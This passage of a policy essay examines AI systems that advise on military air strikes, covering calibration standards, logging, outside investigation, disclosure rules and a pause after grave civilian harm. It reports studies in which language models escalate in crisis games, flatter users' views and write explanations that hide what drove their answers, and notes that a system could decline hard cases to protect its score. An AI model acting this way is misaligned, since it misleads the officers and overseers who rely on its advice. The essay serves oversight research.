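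Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course for officers could therefore increase overreliance if it gives them confidence in the system without teaching them how it fails. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses warned the US Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions.

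### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can also advise on whether to fight at all. Researchers have studied this by having the models play leaders or advisers in invented crises.

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence* | Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play rival nuclear powers in 21 games | At least one side uses tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, and no model ever gives in |
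| Jensen and colleagues (2025), *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* | Seven models choose responses in 400 scenarios written by experts | Some models recommend far more escalation than others, and most recommend more for the US and Britain than for China and Russia |
| Lamparth and colleagues (2024), *Human vs. Machine* | 214 national security experts and several GPT models respond to the same US–China crisis | Broad agreement, but significant differences over particular actions |
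| Rivera and colleagues (2024), *Escalation Risks from Language Models* | Copies of one model play eight nations for 14 turns, with five models in all | All five models escalate at times, in ways that are hard to predict, and a few runs end in nuclear attacks |

Payne's result is the most alarming, but a 95 per cent rate in a game does not predict the rate in a real crisis. The models played leaders in a contest whose ladder of available moves included nuclear weapons, and no human players faced the same games for comparison. Full-scale nuclear attacks on cities were rare. For anyone choosing an adviser, the more useful finding is that behaviour depended on the set-up. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but much more aggressive when given a deadline, so an official who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious.

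Rewording a question can also change the advice. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for written recommendations in a crisis and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the question changed the recommendations more than the random variation that developers build into the answers did. Some of the resulting plans had almost nothing in common. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but two officers who describe the same crisis in different words could still receive different advice without knowing it.

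### Rationales written to order

RYAN's model produced a percentage, and a collateral damage estimate is a number calculated from a formula. A language model can also write the paragraph that justifies the number. An officer who favours assaulting the port can ask for the case for an assault and receive five clear paragraphs that give expected casualties of 500 for the assault and 2,000 for a siege. A colleague who favours the siege can ask the same model for the opposite case and may receive an equally well-written answer, with figures that support the siege.

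Human staffs also write what their superiors want, as the KGB's London officers did. But a staff officer takes hours or days to produce an estimate, and has colleagues who will remember if last week's memo said the opposite. People also sometimes refuse to give an estimate. In 1945 the Joint War Plans Committee wrote that it could not estimate the losses from a blockade, so readers at least knew that nobody had a figure. A language model asked the same question can easily produce a figure.

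Language models that write fluent rationales also make a document dated before a strike weaker evidence of what the planners were thinking. If an officer who has already decided to strike can get a full justification in a minute, the file will contain a careful argument that predates the strike but had no influence on the decision.

Several experiments support part of this worry. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants praised the same argument more when the user claimed to like it than when the user claimed to dislike it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) added hints towards a wrong answer to test questions, for example by having the user suggest it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote plausible explanations for the wrong answers that almost never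 mentioned the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged this only about a quarter of the time. The forecasting models that copied market prices from their prompts suggest that users can influence a model's numerical estimates too.

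None of these experiments involved casualty estimates, military staff or the models inside Maven in 2026. They show that a language model's conclusion can follow a user's preference while its explanation gives other reasons, but not how much an officer's preference would change a predicted death toll or whether officers would notice. Researchers could measure the change by giving a model the same facts about the river crossing many times, varying only which option the officer prefers, and recording the casualties it predicts for each.

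## Calibration standards for military AI advice

The United States and Britain have rules on how intelligence analysts should express uncertainty and how armed forces should test AI. None of the main published rules appears to require anyone to compare stated probabilities with what happened afterwards.

### The rules in force in December 2026

American intelligence analysts work under Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026, and there is no public sign that ODNI has withdrawn it since. Analysts should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome, explain how their judgement depends on assumptions, and point out when that judgement has changed. They must express likelihood in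 set terms, each with its own range of percentages.

British analysts have a similar scale, which Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The current version is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the analysts.

| Expression | US range | UK range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance (US), remote chance (UK) | 1–5% | Up to about 5% |
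| Very unlikely (US), highly unlikely (UK) | 5–20% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance (US), realistic possibility (UK) | 45–55% | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Very likely (US), highly likely (UK) | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | 95–100% |

The first row is too wide for decisions about air strikes. An adviser who gives each of 1,000 strikes a "remote chance" of killing civilians might be predicting 10 harmful strikes or 50. PHIA prefers words because a number can make a judgement look more precise than it is. That worry is reasonable for an analyst's opinion, but when software has already calculated a probability, converting it to words only loses information.

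Reviewers check American intelligence reports for qualities such as sourcing and clear argument. Accuracy is also a standard, and ODNI points out that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy later. But the directive does not require anyone to make that assessment, and the British guidance does not mention it. An analyst whose forecasts keep turning out wrong could therefore pass every review of sourcing and argument. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the reviewers' rating method is reliable or valid. Scoring accuracy would not be enough either. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) finds faults in all three usual tests of a report: its method, its accuracy and its effect on the decision maker.

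The US Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets rules for testing military AI under realistic conditions and has no public replacement so far. Testers must assess whether a system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, as the department's five AI principles require. They also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. The performance measures include accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall (the share of real targets found), all of which score yes-or-no answers rather than probabilities. The Pentagon left generative AI out of the manual until testing methods mature, so these rules do not cover language models.

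Rules also need people to enforce them. The Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told a congressional watchdog that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The Pentagon has since renamed its main AI office, which issues guidance on testing, and experts want it to publish more about its work (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

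Britain's main policy is JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It was due for review by November 2026, but the ministry does not seem to have published a successor. Project teams must set performance targets, show that the system meets them, and monitor it in use. A team could meet the monitoring rule by measuring calibration or by choosing an easier measure. The policy recommends, but does not require, that AI models provide measures of uncertainty. The ministry calls the policy an "aiming point". Cole and Wilkinson still see a need for mandatory testing in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

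The five standards below are a new synthesis of existing proposals and lessons from the earlier cases. The practical steps are also new, except where a source is named. The standards are written for AI systems that advise on air strikes, but most would also suit a human staff.

### Name the event, the people, the period and the baseline

Mandel and Barnes could not score some of the Canadian forecasts because the wording was too vague. An AI system that reports "collateral risk: 5 per cent" creates the same problem, because the figure might be the chance that a civilian dies, the chance that anyone is hurt, or the share of people nearby who will be harmed.

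ODNI already asks analysts to specify the outcome and its timing. An adviser on strikes should also specify which people it counts, since the Israeli officers said that police and civil defence staff were treated as targets at some times and not at others. It should also state the alternative to the strike, because a strike may look better compared with doing nothing than with waiting a few hours. The software could withhold the probability until all four are specified. A forecast might then read: "There is a 5 per cent chance that this strike kills at least one civilian within 200 metres in the next 24 hours, against 1 per cent if the aircraft waits until dawn."

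Officers may reply that urgent decisions leave no time for this. A former analyst wrote in The Cipher Brief that very few of the thousands of assessments they had worked on used the official probability scale, and that the best intelligence work is often a quick email or phone call. Commanders can have even less time, as when troops were under fire in Mosul.

Software can fill in a forecast's event, people and period almost instantly, because it already has the target, the weapon and the time. The baseline takes longer because somebody has to think of an alternative. When troops are under fire, there is no time for this, and the system should state that nobody has compared an alternative. Planned strikes do leave time. The record behind the attack on the school in Minab had been wrong for years, so there was time to check it. An armed force should also count how often its officers use the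 exception for urgent strikes, or they may start to call every strike urgent.

### Give a range and show what changes it

Truman's advisers gave him two very different ways of estimating casualties on Kyushu and, as far as the minutes show, did not point out the difference. An AI adviser can make such differences visible by running at least two methods. It can also try plausible high and low values for any doubtful input and show which input affects the estimate most. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, similarly wants safety cases for AI to include the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of risk.

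A language model needs a further check, because its answer may depend on the wording of the question or on what the user seems to want. The system could give the model the same facts in several wordings, some written as if by an officer who favours the strike and some as if by one who opposes it, and report how far the answers differ.

The spread between methods shows how much their estimates differ, but it has no known chance of containing the true figure. Methods can also agree because they share a mistake, as the 1945 estimates for southern Kyushu did. The developers need to know how often past ranges contained the actual result before they can attach a percentage to a new one.

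There is little evidence that ranges would paralyse commanders, as some of them fear. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, percentages made officials more willing to wait, but waiting for better information is often sensible before an irreversible act. Obama ordered the raid on bin Laden's compound despite conflicting estimates. He found them confusing, though, so a system should also give one central estimate for officers to start from.

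A greater danger is that officers will pick whichever end of the range suits them. If a strike needs higher approval when more than 5 civilian deaths are expected, and the estimates run from 1 to 6, an officer who wants to go ahead will quote the 1. The rules should settle beforehand which estimate counts. The highest is safer, because the limit is meant to bring in a second opinion when a strike might do a lot of harm.

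### Log the estimate before the decision and never overwrite it

The figure of a million casualties in Truman's 1953 letter came from an aide's edits. Historians can trace it only because the draft and the memo survive. Records of AI advice may be worse. After a strike in Iraq in 2024, the US military said it had no way of knowing whether AI had been involved. In Britain, JSP 936 requires staff to label any document they use AI to produce. But Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produced. That makes it hard to find the documents later and learn how often the AI was wrong.

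A useful log entry would contain the time, the software version, the data, the exact question, the answer and the officer's decision. A revised estimate would go into a new entry beside the old one. The log should also include strikes that commanders rejected and estimates that nobody used. If an officer asks the same question five times, gets 2, 6, 7, 7 and 9 expected deaths, and reports the 2, only a complete log would show the other four estimates.

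*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) calls for developers to build auditability into these systems from the start. PHIA (2025) also lists "auditable" among its standards for analysts, but it means that a report should cite its evidence, and those citations would not reveal four discarded estimates.

Automatic logging takes officers no time, so it wouldn't delay urgent decisions, but people behave differently when they know a record exists. In 1945 the planners removed the casualty table from Truman's briefing paper. Officers who fear a log might agree on a figure by telephone or stop asking for forecasts. They could also log a persuasive rationale that a language model wrote but that had no influence on the decision.

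This objection shows that the log can't prove why an officer acted. It is a much weaker objection to using the log to score the software, because scoring requires only the estimate and the outcome. Officers might also be more candid if their superiors promised not to punish honest estimates that turned out wrong.

### Let outsiders establish what happened

Larry Lewis has argued for years that the Pentagon should compare its estimates with actual casualties. A unit that counts the dead from its own strike has a reason not to look very hard. The Canadian study avoided this problem by using outside experts.

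The American and British defence departments already separate a system's developers from its evaluators before it enters service. American testers withhold data from developers, and British projects need a separate verification team. The same separation could continue after a strike. Investigators with their own commander and budget would choose strikes at random, including ones that everyone believed were harmless, and record their findings before seeing the casualty estimates.

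Investigators would also need to be able to answer "unknown". Suppose they try to investigate 200 strikes, reach 120 of the sites and find that 12 of those strikes, or 10 per cent, killed civilians. The share for all 200 could be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent, because nobody knows about the other 80. An air force that assumed those 80 had killed no civilians would report 6 per cent.

Investigators often can't reach the site of a strike. In Iran, for example, the United States bombed thousands of targets on territory it did not control. Many individual strikes therefore can't be checked, but a random sample of a few hundred would be enough to estimate an overall rate. Where a visit is impossible, satellite images, hospital records and telephone interviews could help. If a whole region remains closed, its outcomes remain unknown, and the system's forecasts there should not be counted as accurate.

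### Give no figure where nobody has tested the system

An AI adviser should be able to decline to give a figure, as the Joint War Plans Committee did for the blockade of Japan. Under JSP 936, project teams must define the conditions in which a system has performed acceptably and demonstrate that it behaves safely outside them. For a system that advises on lethal decisions, behaving safely outside those conditions means giving no figure.

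The developers would list the tested conditions, such as the type of building, the weapon and the age of the images, with the number of independent cases behind each. The software would check every request against this list and, if the request fell outside it, show the officer "no tested estimate" and the reason. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach in which developers make explicit claims about a system and keep the supporting evidence up to date while it is in use. They might claim, for example, that when the system gives a 5 per cent chance of civilian deaths in a town, the true rate is between 3 and 8 per cent.

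The list would also have to change when officers find new uses for the software. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators later used it for targeting. Such a change should trigger new tests as well as the new legal review they recommend.

A sceptic might object that wars differ too much for past scores to count at all. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that cover every aspect of a battlefield. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to performance in operations. These are strong reasons not to apply a score from one war to another, or from open country to a city, and the objection is right to that extent.

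But it is a reason to withhold untested estimates. It also doesn't rule out learning within a war. The results of a hundred strikes on warehouses in March are some evidence about strikes on similar warehouses in April, provided investigators keep checking whether conditions have changed.

A system that withholds a figure when a situation is new may leave an officer without help when it is most needed. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The officer can still make an estimate, but then everyone knows that it is a person's judgement. Developers may also make a system decline hard cases to protect its score, so anyone who reports the score should also report how many requests the system declined.

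### When a good score becomes a licence

An accurate forecast of civilian deaths does not justify those deaths, even if the system that made it meets all five standards. The commander must still weigh the military advantage and consider the alternatives.

Officers may lose sight of this, as some commanders did when they treated a casualty cut-off as an allowance. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that decision makers were more willing to trust AI-based findings when non-AI sources supported them. That is a good habit, but a system's good test score could discourage officers from looking for other evidence.

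This objection succeeds, because people can still misuse better estimates. The armed forces can reduce the danger through their rules for approving strikes. No score or low estimate should be enough on its own to authorise a strike, and the commander should see the expected civilian deaths for the whole campaign as well as for the next strike. It would also help to list the system's past results, including the strikes where it was wrong, instead of giving it a grade.

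### One recommendation, before and after

Suppose an AI system recommends bombing a warehouse in a port town after identifying the building as a likely store for enemy rocket launchers. Its message reads: "Strike tonight. Confidence 92 per cent. Collateral damage low: 1.2 expected civilian deaths. Lives saved: 40." The revised version of this message uses the same data.

| Standard | Original | Revised |
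|---|---|---|
| Event, people, period and baseline | "Collateral damage low" | Civilians killed in the warehouse or the house next door within 24 hours of a strike tonight, compared with waiting a day while a drone watches |
| Range | 1.2 expected deaths | 1.2 from the peacetime population table (a 20% chance of killing about 6 people); 6.0 if displaced families are in the house, as phone signals suggest (a 50% chance of killing about 12) |
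| Log | Only the latest result | All four results since noon, two of which were 6.0 |
| Outcomes | None | Of 60 earlier strikes in towns with a 20% forecast, outside investigators found that 14 killed civilians and 31 did not, and could not tell for 15 |
| Untested conditions | "Confidence 92 per cent"; "Lives saved: 40" | No figure for whether the launchers are still there, because the newest image is nine days old and nobody has tested the system on images older than two days; no figure for lives saved or for the deaths that waiting might cause |

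If strikes with more than 5 expected civilian deaths need higher approval, the local commander can go ahead on the original message. With the revised message, the decision goes to a more senior officer because the highest estimate is 6.0. That officer also has reason to doubt the 20 per cent figure, because civilians died in 31 per cent of the earlier strikes with a known result, and the share for all 60 is between 23 and 48 per cent.

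The 92 per cent figure measured only how closely the nine-day-old image resembled a launcher. A drone could take a new picture within the hour. The senior officer may have good reason to strike tonight if it shows crews loading rockets, even at the risk of killing a dozen people next door. If the launchers have gone, there is no reason to bomb the warehouse, however low the casualty estimate.

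## What should be disclosed, and to whom

The revised warehouse message suits an officer who has to decide tonight. That officer's legal adviser, a legislator and an ordinary citizen need different information, some of which would help the enemy if it became public. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify who receives what, and when.

### Four audiences

A commander needs the assumptions behind a recommendation, the age of the data and any disagreement among the staff, in a form that takes a minute to read. For the warehouse, the commander needs to know that the newest image is nine days old, that the lower casualty estimate assumes an ordinary household next door, and that one intelligence officer thinks displaced families have moved in.

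Disagreement is the easiest of these disclosures to lose. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that many people with different expertise check one another in conventional planning, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Some of the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff used to argue against proposed strikes as a "red team", according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). If software takes over the work of a dozen planners, someone still needs to have the job of arguing against its plans.

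The legal adviser needs to know what was verified and how. "Target confirmed" could mean that a drone filmed launchers at a warehouse this afternoon, or that an analyst accepted the software's match with an old image. Because the law requires every feasible precaution, the adviser also needs a list of the feasible checks that nobody made, such as sending a drone that could reach the warehouse within an hour.

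Legislators and inspectors have to judge a whole series of strikes, so they need the estimates, the outcomes and the date of every change to a threshold, including the score above which software flags a person as a combatant. Suppose civilian deaths rise from 40 in March to 90 in April. On 1 April, the air force installed new targeting software and also raised the number of expected casualties above which a strike needs a higher commander's approval, from 3 to 10. Legislators who know only about the software may well blame it. If they also know about the new limit, they can consider it as a possible cause and ask how many of the deaths came from strikes that would have needed a higher commander's approval under the old one.

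The public needs total results and the policy behind them, including how many strikes the armed forces made and investigated, how many civilian deaths they found, how many cases remain unresolved and whom they count as a civilian. People should also know whether AI helped to choose targets and who has the power to change the limits. None of this requires disclosing the coordinates of a building or the name of an informant.

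### Why an explanation can't replace a record

When an officer asks a language model why it recommended the warehouse, the model can write a clear answer in seconds. But that answer is new text and may leave out whatever actually changed the recommendation, as the experiments with hints showed.

Suppose the model's stated reasons for choosing the warehouse are its heavy doors and frequent lorry traffic, and the record shows that the model had only one image, which was nine days old, and that an officer had asked it for "the best case for striking tonight". An investigator with the record can give the same inputs to the same version of the model, then remove the officer's phrase or add a new image, and see whether the recommendation changes. The investigator should repeat each run many times, because a model's answers vary at random.

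Nobody can run this test if the version that gave the advice no longer exists. The House Armed Services Committee's text of *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets the Pentagon a goal of putting new AI systems on its main platforms within 30 days of their public release. At that pace, the model that advised on a strike in March could be gone by June. The bill also requires a registry of each system's version history, but an investigator would need a working copy of the old version as well.

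A record of inputs and versions does not make a model fully understandable. Human Rights Watch lists several reasons why users cannot see how a system reached its output. The system may leave no readable trace of its reasoning, users may have no information about its data, and errors may come from the way sensors and programs interact. Governments and companies may also keep details secret, and staff may lack documents, time or training. The record supplies the missing data and documents and helps to trace an error through a chain of programs, but it does not reveal the model's reasoning. The model's own explanation is still useful as a list of claims that somebody can check, such as whether lorries were present.

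### Which rules reach systems that only advise

Many of the rules on military AI concern autonomous weapons, so they often do not cover a system like Maven.

| Rule or process | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach systems that advise? |
|---|---|---|
| US civilian-harm policy | In force, with few staff to apply it | Yes, because it covers civilian harm however officers planned the strike |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | In force | Yes, as tools to adopt quickly |
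| Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons | In force; the president ordered an update in June | Not in general |
| US defence act for 2026 | In force; main AI deadlines fall in 2027 and 2028 | Yes, if at least 500 people a year use the system |
| US defence bill for 2027, House committee text | Not law when last reported | Yes, explicitly |
| EU AI Act | In force | No, if the use is exclusively military |
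| UN exchanges on military AI, June 2026 | Informal talks | Yes, as a subject for discussion |
| UN decision on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Experts have two years to draft rules | No |

The Pentagon's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes this statement and contrasts it with the defence act for 2026, in which Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks. The act also requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major systems by January 2028. Those dates are very late for software that helped to plan a war in early 2026. The act's threshold of 500 users could also exclude a powerful system that only a small targeting cell uses.

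The president's order of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The House committee's text would require policies for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including the choice of targets and weapons. The policies would have to cover testing, training and the ability to audit a system. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the Pentagon would report to Congress on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. Legislators most need to know how casualty estimates compared with outcomes, but the text does not require the Pentagon to report this.

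The Senate committee's version has more detailed rules on autonomous weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that it includes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in authority over lethal force. The provision alone would do little about bad advice, since a person already approves the strikes that Maven recommends. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version by mid-October, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

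Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the systems fire weapons or give advice. If a company also sells the same system to civilians, the Act applies to that civilian use, but this gives nobody a right to learn how an army uses it.

The UN exchanges in Geneva in June dealt with military AI in general, but Human Rights Watch focused its briefing for them on systems that support decisions about force. It asked states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist, and to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force. The exchanges were informal and could not bind any government. On 21 November, governments at another UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, The Science Diplomat reported that month. They left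 open whether the rules would be binding. The rules would not cover a system that leaves the attack to a person, even if that person approves everything the system recommends.

### A policy without the staff to apply it

American civilian-harm policy has the widest reach because it applies regardless of the technology officers use. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have such a policy, to give the public a way to report civilian casualties, and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) records that the center had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. It describes this as a cut of about two thirds, but these figures amount to a cut of more than three quarters.

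The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives in its plan to reduce civilian harm. The department then reversed some of this progress and stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to start operating that October. Without that database, inspectors have a much harder time comparing estimates with outcomes across commands.

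The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which the law requires it to have. Representative Adam Smith went further, telling the head of the army, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* also describes the findings as violations. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the inspector general's recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

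Defense Secretary Hegseth supported the cuts because he thought the programme conflicted with "maximum lethality", and the army's acting secretary called it redundant. But the commanders Hegseth consulted opposed abolishing it. Central Command warned that losing its programme staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. It wanted to keep all 16 and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the war with Iran began. In April 2026 a senior official proposed restoring the programme with 70 full-time staff, compared with just under 200 before the cuts.

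### What a supplier may know or limit

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon became public in February 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. This argument is serious because soldiers might die if a supplier changed or withdrew a model during a battle, and voters have no say over the supplier's decisions. But a company has a legitimate interest in how a customer uses its product, and may know about weaknesses that the customer has not found.

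Courts have disagreed about the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one and accepted the government's security argument. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Both cases concern the designations, so neither seems to give a supplier the right to see how the military uses its model.

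Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the military from using Claude to summarise intelligence or help rank targets for people to approve. Shoker and Dorsey criticise AI companies' "red lines" for this reason, arguing that focusing on extreme cases draws attention away from the advisory systems the companies are helping to build now. Shoker used to lead the geopolitics team at OpenAI, a major competitor of Anthropic, but the criticism applies to OpenAI too.

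A supplier could learn about failures without controlling operations. The military could run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, where the supplier could not alter it, and send back error reports with names and places removed. One report might be that the model treated an old image as current in 14 of 200 tests. In return, the supplier would disclose its test results, the model's known weaknesses and the changes in each new version. Its present tests may not be enough because, according to Shoker and Dorsey, the tests that decide whether a model is safe to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

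Before a war starts, the contract should state any limits on use, and legislators should be able to read it. A company that cannot accept the terms can refuse to sell. If the public thinks the terms allow too much, Congress can change the law, which would bind every supplier.

### Objections to disclosure

A military cannot publish tonight's targets or reveal what its satellites can see, but the reasons for secrecy usually weaken with time, and they apply much less to a legislative committee that already handles secrets. In 2017 the Pentagon released its findings on the Mosul strike while the campaign against Islamic State continued. After the Minab strike, Iran knew where the missiles had landed. Explaining how an outdated record led to the attack might reveal something about American databases, but that does not justify withholding the whole explanation, because the Pentagon could leave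 out technical details.

Publishing a casualty limit is riskier. If an enemy learns that a strike needs a general's approval when the expected civilian deaths exceed 10, it can move 11 civilians into its headquarters to delay the strike by several hours. Some armed groups use civilians as shields even though it is illegal. The current limit should therefore be kept from the public, but legislators can see it, and the public can know that a limit exists, who may change it and what it was in earlier campaigns.

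Officers may also fear that a candid record will end their careers or put them on trial, and this fear could lead them to write less down. But a commander's legal liability depends on what he knew or should have known, so a candid record also protects an officer who made a careful decision that went badly. Damages are a smaller concern in the United States, where the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. Immunity for everything in a record would go too far, because it would also protect an officer who ordered a strike on a building he knew was a school.

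The last objection is that publication can make killing look respectable. A report full of percentages suggests careful management even if the results are terrible. The civilian protection center's annual report, for instance, mentions progress in each area of the center's work in a year when the center lost most of its staff. There is no complete answer, but it helps to publish numbers of people as well as rates, to describe the worst strikes individually, and to let outside investigators comment in the same document.

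### Delay, cleared auditors and totals

Governments can reveal more without helping an enemy by delaying publication, by giving secrets to auditors with security clearance, or by publishing only totals.

| Method | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Current operations and limits | It comes too late to prevent the next mistake, and officials can extend the delay |
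| Cleared auditors | Nearly all secrets | The public cannot check their work, and officials can ignore their advice |
| Totals | Individual targets and sources | A total can hide the worst strikes and leave out whole groups of victims |

Auditors should receive disclosures first because they can examine a problem while there is still time to correct it. They can also criticise the Pentagon in public, as the inspector general did in a report on civilian harm, published with secret passages removed. The report's recommendations remained unresolved, so auditors need a way to report ignored warnings directly to legislators.

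A casualty total is useful only if it is clear which deaths it counts. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's count for 2025 excludes everyone killed in the strikes on alleged drug boats. According to Defense One, a campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 accounts for 153 civilian deaths. Most of them occurred in two strikes, and an average over the whole campaign would obscure how many deaths those two caused.

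A total also has to show what remains unknown. In May 2026 the commander of the war in Iran said the US had no means to corroborate reports of strikes there, according to The Intercept (2026). That does not support a count of zero, even if it honestly describes what his staff could do. A study for the civilian protection center suggested that when a war is too large for the military to investigate every incident, it could estimate harm across whole areas. This would be less precise but would give legislators and the public a figure.

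The three methods work best together. Auditors with security clearance could see the full records immediately, the public could receive totals every year, and the armed forces could release the files on individual strikes after a fixed period, say five years. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade the auditors.

### A pause after grave civilian harm

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, the commentator Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should automatically trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public account of the system's role. He borrows the idea from software companies that stop releasing new features when a service fails too often. The House committee's text requires nothing like this, and explicitly allows the Pentagon to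 continue current operations while it updates its policies.

After the strike on the school in Minab, the US attacked thousands more targets. A pause under such a rule could have given officers time to look for other outdated records, beginning with buildings next to military bases. Instead, the people who might have done this work were presumably busy preparing the next strikes.

A grave incident does not prove that a system is worse than the alternative. If each strike has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 50 civilians, a campaign of 13,000 strikes has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one such incident. Planners of a large campaign should therefore expect a pause even if their software is very good. The incident is a reason to investigate, and the review should decide whether the software caused it.

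Suspending only the software could also lead to more civilian deaths if officers keep attacking at the same rate from the same old records, without a tool that might have found the school. Pausing the type of strike that went wrong would be better. After Minab, that would have meant pausing planned attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody had recently checked. Troops under fire should still be able to call for help, since a rule that left them undefended would not last long.

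The rule would also give commanders a reason not to find civilian deaths and an enemy a reason to invent them. So an independent inspector should have the power to order a pause, and should be able to consider photographs, hospital records and reports from groups such as Airwars. The first pause could be short, perhaps 72 hours, and the inspector could extend it if the military had not checked similar targets.

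A full investigation takes longer, and the Pentagon still had not published its findings on Minab in late October. If every pause lasted until publication, the armed forces would resist the rule, and secrecy could prolong the pause indefinitely. Strikes could resume once the military had checked comparable targets and a named official had accepted responsibility in writing. The audit would continue, with its own deadline for a public report.
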